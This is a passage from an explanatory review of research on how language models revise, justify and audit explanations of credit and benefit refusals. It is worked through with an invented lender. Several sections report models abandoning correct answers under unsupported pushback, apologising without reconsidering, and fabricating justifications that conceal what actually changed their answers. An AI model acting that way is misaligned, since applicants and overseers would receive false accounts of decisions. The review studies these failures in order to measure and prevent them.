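At every stage, the revision affects only the cases on which the rules disagree. Rago and Martinez call this requirement *relevance*, meaning that a revision may drop an existing rule only if that rule contributes to a contradiction. They also want *uniformity*, meaning that if two pieces of feedback conflict with the existing rules in the same way, both revisions should keep the same existing rules. For example, two applicants who make the same complaint should get the same revision, even if one is polite and the other is furious.

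These revisions change the rules that describe the model, but the model keeps deciding as before. Rago and Martinez measure the gap with *coherence*, which is the share of the known cases covered by a rule where the model's decision matches the rule. If the lender's records contain 200 applicants without debts and the model approved 150 of them, the officer's new rule has a coherence of 0.75. A letter citing the rule would misdescribe the model in a quarter of those cases. Rago and Martinez suggest using such a measure to decide when to retrain the model.

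They also warn that accepting only part of someone's feedback can introduce bias, for example if the accepted part applies only to an ethnic minority. Their paper is a theoretical proposal without an implementation, and it considers one rule at a time.

For the lender, the kind of objection and the authority of the person making it seem to matter more than whether the system is in development or already deployed. If a payslip proves that a recorded income is wrong, it should override the record even after deployment. Company policy on the debt limit should stand if a single officer disagrees with it, even during development. Existing rules do deserve more protection, though, once thousands of people have received letters based on them.

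### Training a model to use corrections

Even when a correction is right, a model may fail to use it. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, give an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received a precise correction to a maths solution and repeated the same wrong answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, trains a model to do better:

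1. A student model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the conversation ends.
3. If it is wrong, a teacher model explains where the student went wrong. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it has the solution in front of it. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again. If it runs out of turns, it earns nothing.

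When the researchers evaluated existing models with the same kind of teacher, their checks flagged a revealed solution in only 0.3% of cases. After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set of maths problems. Although it had trained only on maths, it also became better at using a teacher's corrections outside maths.

| Test with a teacher | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with corrections |
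|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average gain was seven percentage points, two-thirds of which came from the linguistic puzzles. On ten other tasks without a teacher, such as playing Wordle and solving a maze, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. The model became slightly worse at editing code and at a word game. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict the teacher's comments as well. It could then criticise and correct its own work, and did better that way than with the teacher's help.

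In these tasks, the teacher has the solution and comments only after a wrong answer, whereas a person who objects to an explanation may be mistaken. Because the student never receives a mistaken objection, it can learn to change its answer after any objection. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the training could encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, but they didn't test this.

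A maths problem also has a fixed answer, unlike the explanation of a refusal. The lender could adapt the method by giving the teacher the results of its postcode swaps and rewarding letters that match them. It would have to add objections to correct letters and reward the model for leaving those letters unchanged.

### Giving way without a good reason

Several experiments measured how often models *capitulate*, meaning they abandon a correct answer when someone disputes it without good grounds. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen recent models correct student solutions to engineering problems. The student insisted that the work was wrong and asked where the mistake was. On problems the model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution 1.6% of the time, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash did so 50% of the time. Skill at solving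 the problems did not reliably predict whether a model would confirm a correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions.

The student in this test also claimed that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the work, which would be real evidence if true. The researchers didn't also ask about the same solutions neutrally, so some rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure. Simpler challenges had smaller effects in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), where asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while false claims from the user reversed 13% to 27.5% of correct judgements.

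The same challenge can also prompt a model to correct a mistake. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told four small open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer to a multiple-choice question. When one Qwen3 model could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. It apparently needed the extra tokens to work through the question again.

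Other studies found less benefit. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), two even smaller models abandoned over 40% of their correct answers to trivia questions and corrected only about 13% of the wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026), which used short factual questions, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. This may be because a model can rework a reasoning problem but can't recover a fact it never learned. Similarly, the lender's model can't work out an applicant's true income by reasoning longer, so it needs her payslip.

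### Apologies and invented reasons

The tone of a reply doesn't show whether the model has changed its position. Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies to challenges from 14 models. The models apologised in 33% of the replies, but kept their original claim in 59% of those cases. Stronger wording drew more apologies, 42% compared with 23% for mild challenges. If a lender's letter begins "You're right, and we apologise", the applicant may reasonably assume that the lender has reconsidered her case when it hasn't.

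A model that does change its answer may give a false account of why. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models questions, then repeated each question after inserting six unattributed lines that asserted a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. When the models were asked to justify their new answers, a judge model found that 95% of the justifications argued from the content of the question and only 1.4% acknowledged any reconsideration. Another 2.9% appealed to other people or a consensus, although the inserted lines mentioned neither.

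Hu and Qu call this part of their study exploratory, and inserted lines aren't the same as a user's objection. But the result suggests how an objection could make a faithful letter unfaithful. Suppose the lender's letter correctly gives the postcode as the reason, and the applicant replies that this can't be true because a street has no bearing on repayment. A compliant model might apologise and write a persuasive letter about income. The decision and its cause would be the same, but the explanation would now be false. These experiments concern answers to questions, so we don't yet know how often models would do this when explaining their own decisions.

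### Why a more stubborn model isn't the solution

Models trained to stand firm when users object often stop accepting good corrections as well. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models, measuring resistance to unsupported objections separately from acceptance of good corrections. The user suggested a wrong answer without evidence when the model was right, and supplied a reference note with supporting evidence when it was wrong.

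Preference training that taught Llama 3.1 to resist unsupported pressure made it 33 percentage points less likely to abandon correct answers on a fact-checking task, but also 54 points less likely to correct its errors when it saw the evidence. Training it on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence worked better, improving both behaviours on three of four datasets. For Qwen3, which had rarely given in to pressure before training, the combined training improved both behaviours on only one of the four.

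Larger models show a similar pattern without extra training. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggested answers and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When a source described as reliable made the same suggestions, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 rejected some correct answers. Instructions to resist users also made models less likely to follow sources described as reliable, although the instructions didn't mention those sources.

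Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is part of a general tendency to revise answers in light of new information, and that models go wrong by giving a bare assertion too much weight. In their tests, the models behaved much the same whether or not the user would see the answer, which suggests that they weren't mainly seeking approval. The models did respond to signs of credibility, which an applicant could exploit by signing her message as a regulator. The lender should therefore use its own systems to verify who is objecting, and never accept the text of a message as proof of authority.

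Adjusting a model's activations directly has run into the same problem. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) pushed an older Llama model's activations away from agreement. The model agreed less with users' opinions, but it also became about 20% less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

Some training methods are better than others at teaching models to accept valid corrections while resisting false claims. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on ordinary examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. Models trained with the paper's method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted false claims well.

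### A test with paired objections

The lender therefore has to measure how its model handles justified and unjustified objections together. It can do so with pairs of cases in which the objection is word for word the same and only the facts differ:

1. Choose 200 applications for which reruns have already established what decided the case.
2. Write one objection for each, and prepare two versions of the file. For "You have my income wrong", the payslip contradicts the lender's record in one version and matches it in the other. For "The real reason was my postcode", the letter hides the postcode's influence in one version, and in the other it correctly cites the applicant's debts.
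3. Give the model the file, the rerun results and enough room to reason, then let it revise the letter or keep it.
4. Compare the final letter with the established facts.
5. As a control, ask the model to check each letter again without any objection.

The *correction rate* is the share of justified objections after which a wrong letter becomes right. The *capitulation rate* is the share of unjustified objections after which a right letter becomes wrong. The numbers below are invented.

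| Version of the model | Correction rate | Capitulation rate | Right letters per 1,000 disputed, starting from 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 600 |
| Trained only to resist pressure | 70 of 200 (35%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 830 |
| Trained on both kinds of objection | 150 of 200 (75%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 870 |

The untrained model spoils nearly half of the correct letters that people dispute, while the stubborn one leaves most of the wrong letters uncorrected. A single score for cases handled correctly would hide this difference, because it would be 67.5% for the untrained model and 65% for the stubborn one.

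The last column uses a formula from Lee. If a is the share of disputed letters that were right to begin with, c the correction rate and k the capitulation rate, the change in the share of right letters is:

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

For the model trained on both kinds, that is 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 70 more right letters per 1,000. Revision helps only while a, the share of disputed letters that were already right, is below c / (c + k), which is 88% for this model. If the lender improves its letters until 90% of the disputed ones are right, the same model will spoil 90 letters per 1,000 and repair 75, so it would have to capitulate less often for revision to help.

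The formula gives equal weight to making a correct letter wrong and correcting a wrong one. The lender may want to weight these differently, especially if a wrong letter would stop someone from challenging a refusal caused by a data error.

The table covers only wrong facts and missing reasons. When someone asks for clearer wording, the lender needs readers to judge the revision and must also check that the reason has stayed the same. If someone disputes a rule or just dislikes the outcome, the model should never change a correct reason or the decision. The lender can count any such change as capitulation, and check that the model passes disputes about rules to the credit committee.

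Aamir and Bin Adil found that grading replies by searching for the correct answer's text underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 percentage points. A reply can mention the right reason and still give the wrong one, which was also a problem for the phrase search that scored disclosure. When the model changes a letter, the lender should also ask it why. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sorts such answers into those that disclose the real influence, those that fabricate another, and those that evade the question, such as "My selection reflects multiple factors and preferences."

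The lender should also take the objections for its test from real correspondence where it can. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis in which real users pushed back more when an assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed, whether or not the assistant was right. A language model playing the user objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. A test written by such a model could therefore contain too few of the confident, mistaken complaints that the lender will receive.

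### What to record

Teso and colleagues list principles for systems that learn from users' corrections, including that changes should be easy to reverse, that the system should always honour feedback, and that users should learn what effect their feedback had. The lender can't obey every objection, but it can answer each one and explain what it did. For that it needs a revision log. An entry for an applicant whose postcode a clerk mistyped might look like this:

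| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objection | Her exact words, with the date |
| Person and role | The applicant, identity confirmed through her account |
| Kind | Wrong fact; a rerun also revealed a missing reason |
| Evidence | A utility bill, and the rating before and after correction (0.35 and 0.80) |
| Versions | The model, policy and letter template in use |
| Letter | Full text before and after |
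| Decision | Refused, then approved |
| Authority | The reviewer who approved the correction |
| Reply | What the lender told her, including why her first letter wrongly cited income |
| Follow-up | A report to the model's owner about reliance on postcodes, and a list of other refusals to rerun |
| Reversal | The steps that would restore the earlier record and decision |

The log should include rejected objections and the reasons for rejecting them, because a pattern may be visible only across many complaints. If forty complaints come from neighbouring streets, a reviewer handling them one at a time may put each down to disappointment with the decision. Only someone who reads them together would think to test whether postcode affected the decisions.

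## Auditing explanations before release and after every change

The lender's revision log records problems only after applicants have received bad letters. An audit checks for problems earlier, by running the finished system on test cases. The lender already has five tests for its letters. The best one to start with is the fifth, which checks whether acting on a letter can change the decision, because a letter can fail this test even if everything in it is true.

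### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar a family from admission if it has net assets over $100,000 or owns a home that is suitable to live in. This family is over the asset limit and owns such a home. Google's Gemma 4 12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brings its assets below $100,000 and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

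Gemma's explanation is correct under the rules, but it lacks recourse validity because no change to the family's assets alone would reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also requires that the person still ask for the same thing, so a student refused one kind of grant hasn't found recourse by applying for another.

A *reason* is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, with no fact that could be left out. An explanation gives recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason that applies. Mathematicians call such a set of facts a *hitting set*. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so an explanation that cites only one of them can't give the family recourse.

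Suppose the lender's program, which applies the 40% limit on debt payments, also refuses anyone whose rent exceeds 40% of their income or who missed a payment in the past six months. The applicant who earns £28,000 pays £1,000 a month towards her debts and £950 in rent, both above the £933 limit. A letter that cites her debts and income gives her recourse, because both limits depend on income and a salary of £30,000 would satisfy them. If she has also missed a payment, the letter must mention that too to give her recourse, because changing her debts or income would not remove that reason for refusal.

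This standard is lenient. Even without the missed payment, the applicant might pay off some debt in response to the letter, and the program would refuse her again because of her rent. The letter still counts as valid because a different change to the facts it cites would have worked. An explanation can also pass by citing every fact in the file, so Arunkumar V measured how many of the cited facts belonged to at least one reason.

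### Seven rule systems and 20 models

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of real rules into programs, which made it possible to compute every reason for every refusal exactly. Three of the rule sets decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, no single reason would have given recourse in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. In the seventh, the reasons all involved the person's role, so any one of them was enough. These figures give equal weight to every possible combination of facts, so they don't show how often real applicants face several reasons at once.

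The study sampled 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained refusals, answering each prompt five times. This gave 141,750 scored explanations across all versions of the prompt. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation gave as reasons, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, and the verdict was the same for 95% of them.

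The standard prompt contained the rules and asked for an audit log explanation of two to four sentences. For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 12B to 99% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The number of reasons made a large difference.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models, asked to name every rule | Four open models with extended reasoning | Frontier models |
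|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a decision had four or more reasons, even the smallest change that would reverse it involved 4.5 facts on average. An explanation that includes only two or three of those facts is accurate but doesn't give the person enough information to get the decision reversed.

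### Why correctness checks miss the failure

Arunkumar V measured how well various checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. AUROC is the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. For refusals with several reasons, checking whether the explanation included a reason that the rules had triggered gave an AUROC of 0.49. Two other checks of correctness scored 0.48.

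The first of these checks reached 0.93 for the small models when a refusal had only one reason, because then the true reason is all anyone needs. When a refusal had several reasons, explanations that gave exactly one of them in full provided recourse 49% of the time. Explanations that gave none in full provided recourse 48% of the time, since they could still mention one fact from each reason.

Judge models also did poorly when asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and their scores separated good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62. Arunkumar V also asked them whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons. On that question, the AUROC was 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B. A lender that wants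 to use a judge should therefore ask it about the outcome, and first test it on cases where a program has already computed the answer.

### What improved the advice

Arunkumar V found that asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change hardly affected recourse validity. Asking models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised it by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%, and by at most five points in the frontier models. The small models then cited 4.6 facts per explanation on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were usually irrelevant.

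Extended reasoning also raised the share of cases in which four open models gave recourse, from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. When Arunkumar V combined reasoning with the request to name every rule, two of these models reached 97% and 98%. Most of the small models also did better when they wrote to the applicant instead of the audit log, but mainly because that prompt had no length limit.

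The most reliable method for the small models was to have the program compute all the reasons and put them in the prompt. Three models given this list gave recourse in 95% of cases on average, and Arunkumar V concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should be built this way. A lender that runs its rules as code can do the same. If it uses a learned model instead, it has no such list and would have to search for reasons by changing facts one at a time and in combination.

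An explanation with recourse validity may still not contain advice that works. When Arunkumar V asked the three small models what should change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something specific enough to try. Making exactly those changes got the request approved for only 17% to 21% of the explanations, although 25% to 34% had recourse validity. The lender's audit should therefore test both the changes a letter suggests and whether any change to the cited facts could succeed.

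Some people who are refused can't do anything to get a different result. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons were based on at least one reason that consisted entirely of facts the study treated as unchangeable, such as citizenship, or of what the person had asked for. The study did not measure whether models tell people this, but an audit can, by including such cases and checking that the letter doesn't lead anyone to fix something that won't change the result.

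The results also matter for the lender's limit of four reasons per letter, which it took from US guidance on credit notices. If five independent reasons apply, a letter that lists only four can't give recourse. Arunkumar V recommends that explanations name every reason or state that more than one applies. The lender could keep its short list and add a sentence saying that more reasons apply and where to find them.

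### Why faithfulness measures disagree

The lender's first test asks whether a letter names the fact that most influenced the decision. Researchers have many other ways to measure faithfulness, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common measures:

- *Infidelity* treats each feature's score as a prediction of how much the output will change when someone alters that feature, and measures the error.
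- *Sufficiency* keeps only the features that the explanation marks as most important, and measures how much of the output is lost.
- *Comprehensiveness* removes those features instead, and measures how far the output falls.

In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different weights to the features. The last two measures use only the two features with the highest weights.

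| Explanation (weights) | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature. But it does worst on sufficiency, because the model scores only 1 when it has only features 1 and 2. It also does worst on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, while removing 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14. All three results are computed without error.

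Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete instruction. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of features can be read in more than one way. It could mean that the decision depends on these features, or that these features alone would have been enough to produce it. Whoever evaluates the explanation has to decide what it means, which altered inputs to compare with the original, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose justifying these choices by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

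They apply this to US credit notices. All three considerations support comparing a refused applicant with people close to the approval line. It is less clear how to treat facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk when they occur together and nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method proposed at Wells Fargo splits the 4 points equally, 2 to each, so a notice listing two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure was wrong, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

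Scoring each factor by what happens when it alone is corrected would fix this case, but it would give no weight to problems that are each enough for a refusal, like the housing family's. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat combinations. Replacing facts one at a time and then in pairs seems reasonable for the lender, whose letters should help people find errors and improve their applications. The lender should record this choice and its reasons with the result, so that an outside auditor can dispute them.

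### Whether some groups get worse explanations

Letters that are good on average can still be poor for some applicants. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied this with data on German credit applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. From each dataset they took 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction from a classifier. They used SHAP to find the three features that had most influenced each prediction, and had five language models turn the results into letters.

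The researchers produced three versions of each letter, each from a different prompt. The first prompt included the person's true protected characteristics, such as sex, age or race, the second left them out, and the third changed one of them and kept everything else the same. The classifier had never used these characteristics, and the researchers stated this in the prompt. By comparing the versions, they could tell whether a difference between groups came from the characteristic itself or from other facts that are more common in one group.

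Differences in faithfulness came from the other facts. One to five years of work experience had counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated more experience as better. The mistake affected women more, since 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini therefore correctly described whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The researchers saw a similar gap between younger and older employees, and labelling the younger ones as older did not close it.

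The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences in faithfulness, largely because they rarely made such mistakes. But they did respond to the characteristics. When race was in the prompt, Sonnet 4.6 included an assurance that gender and race had played no role in its letters to 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers labelled the same non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. The assurance took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the less important features when race was in the prompt and 28% when it wasn't, so these applicants learned less about their own applications.

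GPT-4.1 also wrote less positively to boys than to girls about their predicted school results, and relabelling girls as boys made their letters only as positive as the boys'. The measure of tone was a crude count of positive and negative words from a list developed for product reviews.

Leaving out protected characteristics removed most of the differences in content and tone, but not the differences in faithfulness. GPT-4o-mini even got worse for Saudi women, stating 95.6% of the feature values correctly when their characteristics were in the prompt but only 84.2% when they weren't. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant difference between groups, and only when the characteristics were left out. The study had 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed smaller differences.

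Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, used 80 templates about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each with two versions that differed only in a name or other sign of the person's group. Veldanda gave five models the decision in the prompt and asked them only to explain it, then compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight automated measures, including length, tone, hedging and reading level.

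Veldanda reports highly significant disparities on all eight measures, but almost any variation in wording would produce a significant result, even if it favoured no group. This is because the analysis tested whether the absolute size of each difference was typically above zero, and absolute differences can't be negative. The study also had no control pairs with two names from the same group, which would have shown how much the text changes when the name changes but the group doesn't.

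The results on direction are more informative. One group scored consistently higher in only four of 25 comparisons. Women received explanations that were on average 17 words longer than men's and gave more distinct reasons. Muslims received explanations with fewer distinct reasons and a higher reading level than Christians did, but these results come from only eight templates. Results also varied greatly by model. The average difference in length between paired explanations was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B.

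Veldanda then told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging. No people rated the explanations, so the study can't show whether readers would have noticed the differences or been worse off.

For its own audit, the lender could combine the two designs and add the missing control. It would write letters for the same application under different names, then check whether the letters differ more when a pair of names comes from different groups than when both come from the same group. It should also report the results of its five tests separately for each group. Some differences will be legitimate. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that a letter may mention a woman's strong grades because she has them. But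 a difference that appears when only the label changes is much harder to defend.

### When the lender chooses its own method

All these tests assume that the lender wants to find problems. But the lender may prefer reasons that are hard to dispute, and earlier work cited by Shanklin and colleagues warns that providers can choose such reasons because explanation methods are ambiguous.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show that the main reason for a refusal can change with the comparison group, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. In their simulation, a model refuses an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and is using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the late payments contribute most to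 the applicant's worse score. When the applicant is compared with people who narrowly passed and have more similar payment histories, revolving credit use contributes most, because that group uses only 27% on average. The mathematics of the method doesn't determine which group to use.

The invented lender could exploit this freedom without stating anything false about its calculations. If it compared the refused applicant only with approved people from her side of the river, they would all share her postcode, so the postcode would contribute nothing to the difference in their scores. The method would then report income or debts as the main reason. The lender could defend its choice by saying it had compared her with her neighbours.

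Sudjianto and Burakov's work on credit evidence shows that these methods allow a lender to choose reasons that suit it, but they did not catch a lender doing so. Even if staff don't intend to deceive anyone, they may select against honest explanations without noticing if they try several methods and keep the one whose letters attract the fewest complaints. To guard against this, the lender can choose its method and comparison group before seeing any results and use them for every applicant. It should also let an outside auditor repeat the analysis with other comparison groups.

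### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose requiring anyone who provides an explanation to state which conclusions it supports. Their *explanation card* does this in ordinary language, based on an analysis of how the model behaves on cases similar to the person's. This requirement makes the provider, who can run the model, responsible for preventing misreadings that the recipient cannot detect.

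In one example, based on German credit data, an applicant is refused a loan for lack of savings. The card's advice is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. A change of job or in the number of dependants, however, could alter the decision. The 32-year-old in their earlier example, who planned to save for two years, would have learned from such a card whether her plan could work.

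Günther and colleagues support this with a proof that a counterfactual gives reliable information about the model if and only if it holds throughout a region around either the suggested change or the person's present situation. The card also gives the size of the region, because advice that works only for an exact balance and an exact age is useless in practice.

They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP. Suppose a model predicts heart disease, and a chart shows that age contributes more to the prediction for older patients. The model still might not predict a higher risk if a particular patient were older, because changing the age can also change the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise. The card adds a band that shows how much the prediction itself changes when age varies among similar patients. When the band is wide, doctors should not make the natural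 inference that the patient's predicted risk would rise with age.

A card would prevent some of the failures in this audit. It has to start from a change that reverses the decision, which rules out "reduce your assets below $100,000" for the family that also owns a home. It would also reveal advice that stops working after a small change in circumstances.

It wouldn't stop a provider from choosing which true explanation to give. If the invented lender's model would approve the applicant at an income of £68,000, the lender could issue an accurate card about income that stays valid for every higher salary, without mentioning that a postcode across the river would also have been enough. The lender also writes the card itself, so someone with access to the model has to check it. If the model is too erratic for any simple interpretation, the lender can only say so on the card. Günther and colleagues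 haven't yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real readers.

### Changes that call for a new audit

Audit results apply only to the combination of model, rules, prompt and applicants that the lender tested. If any of these four changes, the lender should repeat its tests before it sends more letters. Veldanda recommends checking explanations at launch and continuing to monitor them in use.

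Upgrading to a new model version can improve one property and worsen another. In Arunkumar V's study, recourse validity was 44% for Gemma 3 27B and 97% for its successor, Gemma 4 31B. But only 80% of the newer model's explanations named a reason that the rules had triggered, compared with 90% of the older model's. Even storing two open models' parameters at a higher numerical precision changed recourse validity by up to nine percentage points. A lender that rents its model should therefore ask the supplier to announce every update, and regularly rerun a fixed set of cases in case an update goes unannounced.

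Each added rule can create another independent reason for refusal. When the lender began refusing people for a missed payment, letters about debts and income no longer told applicants who had also missed one what to change to get approved. The lender can detect this problem before generating any letters by using the rules to list the reasons for refusal in each test case and checking whether those reasons share a fact.

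**A new user group.** The mistake about work experience did little harm to employees with long careers, so an audit of older staff would mostly have missed it. If the lender starts lending to students or self-employed people, it needs test cases with incomes and histories typical of those groups, and it needs people from those groups to check whether they understand the letters. New applicants may also have more reasons against them at once, and even the frontier models did worse on such cases.

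Small edits to an explanation prompt can have large effects. When Arunkumar V reversed the order of the rules for an invented access system, Llama 3.1's recourse validity rose from 32% to 65%, though the new order changed none of the decisions. Removing the rules from the prompt cut Gemma 4 31B's result on public housing from 100% to 15%. Deleting applicants' sex or age from the prompt may not be safe either, since a change of this kind led GPT-4o-mini to misstate more facts about women.
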